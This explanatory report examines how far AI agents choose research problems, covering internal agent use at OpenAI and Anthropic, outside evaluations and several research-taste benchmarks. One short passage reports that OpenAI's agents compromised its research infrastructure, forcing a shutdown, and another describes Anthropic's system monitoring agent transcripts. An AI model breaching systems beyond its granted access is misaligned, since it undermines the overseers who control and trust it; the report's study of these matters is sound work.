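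It is harder to train a machine to judge grant proposals. A large funder has thousands of past awards to learn from, but results can take years to appear, and citations or patents measure only part of what the funder wanted. The funder also rarely finds out what rejected proposals would have produced. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn away, and Hoffman and colleagues could check on passed-over job applicants only because some were hired later.

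Choosing a new direction for a whole laboratory is more like making a multimillion-dollar business loan. A laboratory that started ten projects a year would need 150 years to collect 1,500 outcomes, let alone 1,500 failures. People may also disagree about what counts as a success, and it's not obvious that this choice has a fixed target.

People aren't necessarily good at such choices either, because experts get as little feedback on them as a formula would. A current AI model has learned from a large part of the scientific literature, so it doesn't need 1,500 examples of one particular decision, the way a credit score does. It might already choose well, but this is hard to test. A lender in 1960 could try a formula on old loans and count the defaults. A funder could likewise give an AI model proposals from 2005 and ask which ones to back, but the model has probably read about how they turned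 out.

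## Who chooses the problems in AI-run research today?

In late 2026, people still choose nearly all of the problems that AI agents work on, and agents make a growing number of the smaller choices that follow. Laboratories already use agents every day, without waiting for a fair test of whether AI chooses well. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which use their current models to build the next ones. Both companies are describing their own work, and both have reasons to look advanced to investors and careful to governments.

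### An intern at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI met the goal by its own metrics. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition people still choose the problem, since a task is only well defined once somebody has decided what to aim for. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

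The agents' share of the work grew quickly. Until June 2026 they ran for fewer hours than OpenAI's research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for about three times as many, and in October they averaged 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which covers a second OpenAI report. This measure counts running time, so eight hours in which an agent makes no progress still count as a full workday. The median researcher's usage, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Emberson fitted a similar trend to the company's figures in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

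OpenAI sorted the agents' output into the six categories of Epoch AI's map of AI research. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents produced more in every category, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance fell during the year at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output.

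That last finding is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A decision to switch problems takes one sentence, while the code that follows may run to thousands of lines. So planning would be a small fraction of the tokens even if agents made every plan.

OpenAI's interviews with its researchers are more direct evidence. The researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". When OpenAI sampled ideas from the work behind its GPT-6 Astra model, the researchers credited them to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. So agents had begun to contribute ideas, though for a goal people had set. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human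 edge in ideas would last.

Agents also fail often, and more often on longer tasks. In March they completed 23% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By October the figures had risen to 46% and 35%. Length also made less difference by October, when agents were about three-quarters as likely to complete the longer tasks as the shorter ones, up from a little over half as likely in March. But researchers changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at picking tasks that agents could do.

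The kind of task may matter more than its length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

OpenAI's staff also decide when to stop. On 20 July, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, it further restricted where Astra could run because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, this shifted computing power within the training work that OpenAI analysed. Astra-class models received 59% less, and other models received 17% more, which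 offset about 85% of the drop.

### More ideas than Anthropic can pursue

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

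Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic still reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, although Claude has become better at suggesting the next step in an investigation a researcher has already begun.

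Claude now writes so much code that human review holds up the work. Staff who use capable models also now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

Anthropic relates this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction *s* of a job stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times faster. Suppose choosing and reviewing used to take 10% of the time on a project, and agents now do everything else 20 times faster. The project then goes about seven times faster, and choosing and reviewing take 69% of its new, shorter duration. Even infinitely fast agents could not make the project more than ten times faster.

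The same reasoning casts some doubt on the eightfold figure. Kwa analysed the figure on the online forum LessWrong, where a reader worked through a simple case. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work as before, their output could only double even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise would mean the other work has also become faster, or much of the new code needs less of it. Another possibility raised in the discussion is that teams now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

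Some of the extra work is still worth having. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Few companies would pay an engineer to spend four years on that. But if jobs are ranked by their chance of success times their value, divided by their cost, a low-value job can move to the top when its cost falls far enough, even if people value it no more than before.

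Anthropic plays down the importance of the human share. It argues that ideas as big as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never acquired good taste, each researcher could steer far more work than before. But this argument is about speed, and gives no reason to think the work would go in the right direction if nobody steered.

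Anthropic has also handed some of the checking to AI. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the codebase before they go in. In a test on past changes, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. A separate system monitors what agents have done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for a closer look and sends the 50 or so highest-priority ones to people, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site. This system already sets priorities for human reviewers, but not for the research budget.

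In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure how much of its AI research Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three measures that the public could use to follow AI companies. As IT之家 describes the method, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July and grouped them into 542 types at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

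By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. For most tasks, whoever writes the prompt has already picked the problem, so this share could rise substantially without Claude choosing more of the goals.

### What outsiders can check

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in *When AI Builds AI* that almost all the evidence on automated AI research is what companies choose to publish. Staff surveys are particularly weak evidence. In May, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, criticised the survey of model use in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

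From August to October, a small METR team later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

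This is better evidence than a company's own summary, but readers can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the team found most informative. The estimate also concerns tasks with clear answers, and a laboratory could double its speed on those without changing how it chooses problems. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which would at least let outsiders verify the numbers.

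In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

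On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Nanda's definition of research taste includes picking out the key findings, so a model may do very well on benchmarks and still lack some of the judgement a researcher needs. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. If a laboratory let one model both propose projects and rank them against proposals from its staff, this bias could fill the programme with the model's ideas.

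Epoch AI graded the models by its own standards, and people elsewhere might have graded them differently. But it does not sell the models it graded.

### Scientists outside the AI companies

Most scientists don't direct teams of agents, and many use AI mainly for reading and writing. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

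In the messages, when scientists were exploring directions, they often asked ChatGPT to suggest what to investigate. When they were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or criticize it. AI therefore influences which problems scientists consider, even when a scientist makes the choice. Suggesting a good problem that nobody would otherwise have thought of may matter more than helping to choose from the final shortlist. But if thousands of scientists ask the same model for directions, they may get many of the same suggestions.

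All three members of the team have ties to OpenAI. The scientists had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so they are probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Their messages also can't show what they decided after closing the chat.

Some systems go further and propose hypotheses to test in the laboratory. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes two that appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. One, Google's Co-Scientist, uses several agents to generate ideas, criticise and compare them, and refine the best. Researchers set its objective and decide which proposals to test. In one project, they asked it for existing drugs and other compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They tested selected candidates on four lines of cancer cells and found that the compound KIRA6 was much more active against one line than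 against some of the others.

The other system, Robin, makes more of the later choices. Researchers used it to investigate dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Robin proposed getting certain cells in the eye to clear away more debris. After the first experiments, it recommended measuring which genes were active in cells treated with one compound. A gene involved in moving fats out of cells was more active, which gave the researchers a new clue. Robin then identified two further drug candidates.

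People chose the disease and ran the initial experiments, but Robin chose some of the problems that came up during the research. According to Alon, many of the important problems in research come up this way.

Anthropic has run a similar project in AI safety, in which its agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

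### Who picked the targets of the 2026 discoveries

The best-known AI results of 2026 are in mathematics, where most of the problems were posed before the AI systems existed. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

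The Clay Mathematics Institute named this problem one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for a solution. Mathematicians had therefore judged the problem's value long before OpenAI's agents started on it. OpenAI had to forecast that its agents had a good enough chance of success to justify the computing power. The institute had also specified what would count as a solution, so the agents, like the research intern, had a well-defined task, though a much harder one.

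The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about who found the approach to the solution. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that prompts Buckmaster had given its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. In either case, people had made the problem famous. They also supplied the approach if Buckmaster is right, but the agents may have found it if OpenAI is right. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved breakdown with no outside force, again with a great deal of help from AI.

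Google DeepMind's result in number theory also began with a human conjecture. In the 1980s the mathematicians Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups, which measure how far unique factorisation into primes fails in a number system. On 2 December 2026 DeepMind posted a proof of one case. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) credits a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Guidance can mean anything from naming the conjecture to suggesting each intermediate result, so it is hard for outsiders to divide the credit between Pagano and the agents. A computer verified that the main theorems are true, but this doesn't show who had the ideas.

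Famous conjectures are an easy case for problem choice because everyone in the field already agrees that they matter, and a proof checker can confirm success. An AI that solved all of them would have shown extraordinary skill at execution, and perhaps at choosing intermediate problems, but it would not have had to decide which problems mattered. Someone would also still have to correct errors in the results. OpenAI released a batch of mathematics from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports.

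Biology has fewer such lists. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. No one had named this system beforehand as something to look for. A database search can turn up many oddities, so the important choice may have been which ones to examine more closely.

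It is unclear how much people contributed to that choice. Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

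A full record of the instructions people gave the agents would show who directed the search, but not how valuable the discovery is. Its value depends partly on what the enzymes do, which nobody knew in early October.

### Funders and conferences

Research funders choose among problems on a much larger scale, and several have kept generative AI out of the assessment of applications. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's public biomedical research, barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, gave its assessors a similar instruction in September 2024.

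The NIH's main reason for the ban was confidentiality. A reviewer who pastes an application into a chatbot sends a colleague's unpublished ideas to an outside company. That concern doesn't depend on AI being a poor judge of proposals, and a funder could avoid it by running a model on its own computers.

AI has made proposals easier to write. In 2025 the NIH limited each lead investigator to six applications a year after some submitted large numbers of them, in one case more than 40 in a single round. It suspected that AI tools had generated some of these. The NIH has the same surplus of ideas as Anthropic, on a national scale, but unlike Anthropic it responded by limiting proposals before anyone had judged them.

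*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés et al., 2024) describes a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish funder. An algorithm looks for immature proposals before peer review and suggests removing them. This affects only the bottom of the ranking, and reviewers still choose among the rest.

AI conferences have a similar problem with papers. For its 2026 meeting, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added an AI-written review to those by human reviewers. The AI review gave no score or recommendation, and people decided which papers to accept. The AI can still influence those decisions, because a review that identifies a serious flaw can get a paper rejected even if it gives no score.

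A rule that a person must make the final decision guarantees only that someone signs it. How much that person chooses depends on whether they have the time and confidence to disagree with the AI. The managers in the hiring study often overruled the algorithm, but a programme officer with one afternoon to review 300 flagged proposals would probably overrule an AI less often.

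## Can AI choose research problems as well as experts?

A laboratory that wanted an AI model to choose its problems would first want to know how the model's choices compare with those of experienced researchers. Research has no equivalent of a loan default to count, so the tests use substitutes. *TastyBench* used citations: models read summaries of papers in pairs and predicted which would collect citations faster. They did badly, but the test's creators suspected that citations were a flawed measure of taste anyway. The main tests of 2026 use three other yardsticks: agreement with experts, resemblance to papers that researchers later published, and the preferences of graders who don't know who wrote a proposal. (*TasteVal*, another test from 2026, fixes the problem in advance and so measures experimental taste.)

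### Choosing between two proposals

TASTE tests whether a model can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to fellows in an Anthropic research programme. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer a question that might have led to each proposal, added some questions of their own, and had the model write new proposals to answer them. After several rounds of filtering, 45 questions remained, each with three AI-written proposals.

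Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals as if they were choosing projects for two fellows to carry out in four months. The scale ran from 1, for a typical language-model idea, to 5, for an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Only 20 of the 1,071 scores were a 5, so the test mostly involves choosing among middling proposals. Four researchers independently scored each set of three proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

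To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took one researcher's preference between two proposals and counted how often researchers in the other discussion pair shared it. The result depended on how confident the first researcher was:

| | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than the 50% expected by chance. Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion, and strong confidence alone made little difference. Agreement rose to 68% only when researchers were strongly confident after discussion. Researchers persuading their partners can't explain this increase, because each comparison was between people from different pairs. More likely, discussion helped people find out which of their opinions were well founded. However,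 the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one person didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different forecasts, for example about whether a technique would carry over to new settings, and 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

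For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. The remaining 92 pairs should be easier than most real choices because the close calls were removed. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer on these pairs 77% of the time. The nineteen AI models scored from 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 60% (Fable 5). Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both were among the best models at the time for general agentic work.

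### How firm the numbers are

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a model that guessed at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. If nineteen models guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60%. In practice the models tend to make similar mistakes, which makes a top score that high less likely to occur by chance, but Fable 5's headline score is still weak evidence that it has any research taste.

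The change in score is somewhat better evidence. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored each proposal separately. It was the only model to improve in both versions.

Fable 5 also did much better when the two proposals in a pair answered different questions. Baig and colleagues report that it was right on 69% of those 74 pairs. That leaves only about four correct answers on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing.

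The models probably did worse than the researchers because they tend to reward whichever proposal answers the question best. Both groups were told that all the proposals answered their questions well enough, and that they should judge the research itself. But the models' explanations still relied on the question 42% of the time on same-question pairs, compared with 5% on the others. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 points on the same-question pairs. So some of the gap between models and researchers may come from a habit that training could remove, although 18 pairs is a very small sample.

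The human figure is uncertain too. For many pairs, no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from the researchers who had rated it and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. But four proposals each appear in ten pairs. When those pairs are excluded, 52 remain, and human agreement on them falls to about 70%, while Fable 5 scores 62%. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so much of the test measures how well models match one person's taste.

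The ranking of the models is even less reliable. In the main test, the models had to predict what a particular researcher would say. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, moving ahead of Fable 5, which stayed at 60%. Experienced researchers probably did better at this task than the models of mid-2026, but 17 points is only a rough estimate of the gap. TASTE did not include Fable 5.2 or any GPT-6 model.

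### Choosing the next step

Researchers have usually thought about their own project far longer than anyone who grades it, so *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) used the researchers' own plans as the reference. It used 19 machine-learning papers from between December 2025 and February 2026, after the stated training cut-offs of the models tested. A model read each project's goal and results and chose between two next steps, one recommended by the project's researchers and the other taken from a similar paper. One project had trained AI agents to search biomedical papers. Its researchers wanted to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as following citations, and the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

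Eight models saw each of the 80 pairs twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time. Depending on the model, they picked the authors' direction both times on 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. They picked the alternative both times on 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs. On the rest, the answer changed with the order, so the model had no stable preference.

Ten people also tried 23 of the pairs, seeing each in only one order, and chose the authors' direction in 61% of their 95 answers. If we count the models' answers separately too, the best model agreed with the authors about 75% of the time. Trehan and Chopra don't make this comparison, and the people answered fewer questions, but it gives no sign that models are worse than outsiders at this task.

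A much simpler method would have done better than either by always picking the option more similar to the project description. It would have scored 80%, because the authors' direction was the more similar option in 64 of the 80 pairs, according to standard measures of text similarity. None of the models used this method, but its success means that a high score would not demonstrate good taste. Authors also don't necessarily put their best idea in a list of future work.

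The models' disagreements with the original researchers may be more informative than their scores. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models chose the alternative regardless of which option came first. Most of these choices stayed the same when the prompt changed, including when it asked the models to predict what the original researchers would do. In the recurring disagreements, models often preferred to scale a method up or extend it to new settings when the researchers wanted to improve the method itself or apply it. Trehan and Chopra caution that they did not account for how often each kind of choice was offered. If the pattern is real, laboratories that let different models choose their next steps could still make the same unusual choices.

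### Thinking of a better question

Both of those tests supply the options, but researchers usually have to come up with their own. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested whether models could do so as well as a leading scholar, the political economist James Snyder, who was Hall's advisor and has often written papers with him. They call their test SnyderBench.

Hall and Myers asked nineteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. They gave the models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model made fifteen attempts, and together they produced over 260 usable proposals. Graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were doctoral candidates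 in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. The graders judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important in American politics if nobody knew the answers yet.

On design, graders preferred GPT-4's proposals to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. From January 2026, new models began to look for natural experiments, where chance or an arbitrary rule determines which places a policy reaches. Almost all of these models beat Snyder on design. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its comparisons, according to the Chinese technology news story *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026).

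The questions improved much less. According to 杨, no model from before 2026 and no OpenAI model from 2026 won more than half of its comparisons on the value of the question. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some less capable models. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder.

The comparison with Snyder makes the models' research designs look better than a comparison with a scholar writing today would, because many of his papers are decades old and political scientists have since become more careful about cause and effect. The comparison is probably too harsh on the models' research questions, because Snyder's highly cited papers are the successes of a long career and don't include his weaker ideas. Most political science professors might also do worse than Snyder's best papers, but Hall and Myers did not test any.

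A bigger problem is that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were more valuable, so it isn't clear what would make a question better. But if every grader had chosen at random, each model would have won about half the time, whereas Hall and Myers report that graders found many of the AI questions substantially less valuable. That suggests either that the human graders shared a weak preference, which individual comparisons were too noisy to reveal, or that the AI graders had a strong one.

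### What other researchers went on to do

Snyder is one exceptional person, but in *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with whole research communities. They had AI agents propose new projects based on the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. They then checked how closely the proposals resembled the papers that people published between January and August 2026, which a model trained before 2026 can't have read.

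Two of the six models met that condition. The other four might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training, but this doesn't seem to have helped them, since they matched fewer of the ideas than the two older models did.

Zhong and colleagues collected more than 90,000 proposals. Some agents got only the research area, while others got a particular topic, a map of the field or access to each other's earlier proposals. The researchers first compared the papers cited by each proposal with those cited by each human paper from 2026. If two documents cite 30 papers each and have 10 in common, they cite 50 different papers between them, so their similarity is 10/50, or 20%. The overall score is high only if each proposal has a similar human paper and each human paper has a similar proposal.

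The second comparison was between ideas. A language model summarised every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then judged whether documents matched under each heading. Rarer matches counted for more, so sharing a research plan counted for more than sharing a problem. Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another to establish a human level for each score. On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. No group of agents reached half the human level on either.

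The agents did best on broad directions. In one comparison, agents using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered most of the tasks and methods in the human papers on automated research, but only about half of the combinations of the two. And even when they worked on the same combinations, they seldom came up with the same ideas. The table gives the share of 2026 papers that had a match under each heading, averaged over the four areas and, for the AI models, over the four kinds of instructions:

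| | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24% | 36% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 6% | 12% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 2% | 3% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Part of the reason is that approaches are more specific than problems. Many people who read the same literature will notice the same unsolved problem, but they can try to solve it in dozens of ways. Human papers also match each other far less often on approach than on problem. As the comparison gets more detailed, DeepSeek's match rate falls from about 8% of the human rate on problems to about 1% on plans, while Llama's stays at roughly a quarter to a third. The claim that models can choose problems but can't work out how to solve them therefore fits DeepSeek much better than Llama, and neither model found many of the problems.

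Zhong and colleagues give an example from work on models that divide their network into many "experts" and load only the ones they need. Loading a missing expert takes time. A 2026 paper describes retraining the component that selects experts so that it favours recently used ones. One AI proposal was similar. Another was to leave the network unchanged, try to predict which experts it would need, and load them early. Under the scoring, the second proposal matches the paper on the problem but not on the approach, even though it might work just as well.

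To test whether the unmatched proposals were good ideas that people had overlooked, Zhong and colleagues gave eleven reviewers 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was 4 points on presentation but 20 on expected success. It widened to 26 points for proposals and papers that had no match on the other side. This suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were weaker than the work people did, rather than good ideas they had missed.

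The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, though. It sets untested proposals against published papers, which describe work that someone has already done and thought worth reporting. Reviewers also identified the AI proposals as AI-written in 86% of their reviews, which may have lowered the scores. And the six models did not include the strongest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But using more agents doesn't seem to close the gap. When Zhong and colleagues made some groups up to 17 times larger, the scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

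### Why the two results differ

SnyderBench and *IdeaTaste* measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Models do better on designs than on questions in SnyderBench, but come closer to people on problems than on approaches in *IdeaTaste*. In SnyderBench, a model wins on design if graders find its method more convincing than Snyder's, however different it is. *IdeaTaste* checks whether a model's problem or method matches what people worked on in 2026, however good it is, so a brilliant method that nobody else used counts as a miss.

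The fields differ as well. In Snyder's kind of political science, a research design is a way to get a trustworthy answer, and textbooks explain what makes one good. In machine learning, the approach is often the invention itself. A model that can find a natural experiment may not be able to find a new training method, and the reviewers in *IdeaTaste* expected more of the AI approaches to fail. SnyderBench also tested much stronger models than *IdeaTaste* did, which may matter.

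### Ranking one's own ideas

A research agent would normally have to both propose experiments and choose which to run. *IdeaTaste* covers only the first task and TASTE only the second. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tests them together. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they seemed. The models did this once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. Another AI agent then tried to run every experiment, regardless of rank, and three AI auditors judged them.

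Of 415 experiments, the auditors and two further AI judges rated 194 sound, valuable and new. Three AI reviewers thought 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. About three in five experiments from the four larger models were sound, valuable and new. An agent working alone cost about $15 per paper, including running the experiments, so agents are a cheap source of useful small studies.

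But most of the proposals stayed close to the paper. About two-thirds built on it, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. To see which proposals were obvious, Kanke asked the six models to list follow-up experiments after reading only the paper, and 44% of the proposals matched something on those lists. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of a mathematical argument, both as single agents and as teams. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two-thirds of the experiments that the reviewers considered both non-obvious and beyond the paper.

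The agents were less good at ranking the experiments they had proposed. Their first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the agent had written down first worked about as well. The agent's first choice did better by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). In nearly half of cases, the agent's first choice was also the experiment it had written down first. Agents tended to write down obvious ideas first and then rank their ideas in roughly the order they had written them.

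The agents' forecasts were better than a base rate, the average success rate on the other papers. Kanke measured them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192 and the base rate scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, forecast about equally well, so the agents' work on the project, including searching the literature, had not measurably improved their predictions.

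The agents also favoured experiments that were more likely to turn out as planned. Their first choice passed its threshold in 47% of cases and their last choice in 29%. This preference is reasonable if the aim is a clear result, but a laboratory that always followed such rankings might rarely try anything risky. The agents knew every experiment would run regardless of its rank, so they may have put less effort into the ranking than if money had depended on it.

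Kanke didn't compare the models with human researchers, and AI models made all the judgements of quality. Two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested. The research institute Ai2 found in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* that small changes to how one asks a model about novelty can produce very different verdicts. Using several judges, as Kanke did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove biases that all the models share.

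### What the yardsticks leave out

The tests broadly show that AI models can produce many competent proposals, but none shows a model reliably choosing better problems than experts. The closest result is Fable 5.1's win over Snyder on questions, but the human graders in that test often disagreed. The tests also suggest that a model's other abilities poorly predict how well it chooses problems. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance on TASTE, and GPT-6.2 Astra produced the best designs in SnyderBench but unimpressive questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest marks.

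Llama's result is a reason to be cautious about measuring research taste by resemblance to later work. Researchers choose problems partly because of grants, fashion and the equipment they have, and the measure penalises a model for proposing a good problem that everyone neglected. Even a perfect score would have limited value to a laboratory, because the model would be proposing what people were about to do anyway. The measure is more useful for showing how far an AI-run programme would drift from a human one.

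Agreement with experts is more relevant if a laboratory wants a model to sort proposals the way its own staff would. Agreement can't show that the model is better than the staff, because any disagreement counts as an error. On 16 of the pairs in TASTE, most of the other researchers whose scores Baig and colleagues used for comparison disagreed with the official answer, so a model that sided with them would have been marked wrong on all 16.

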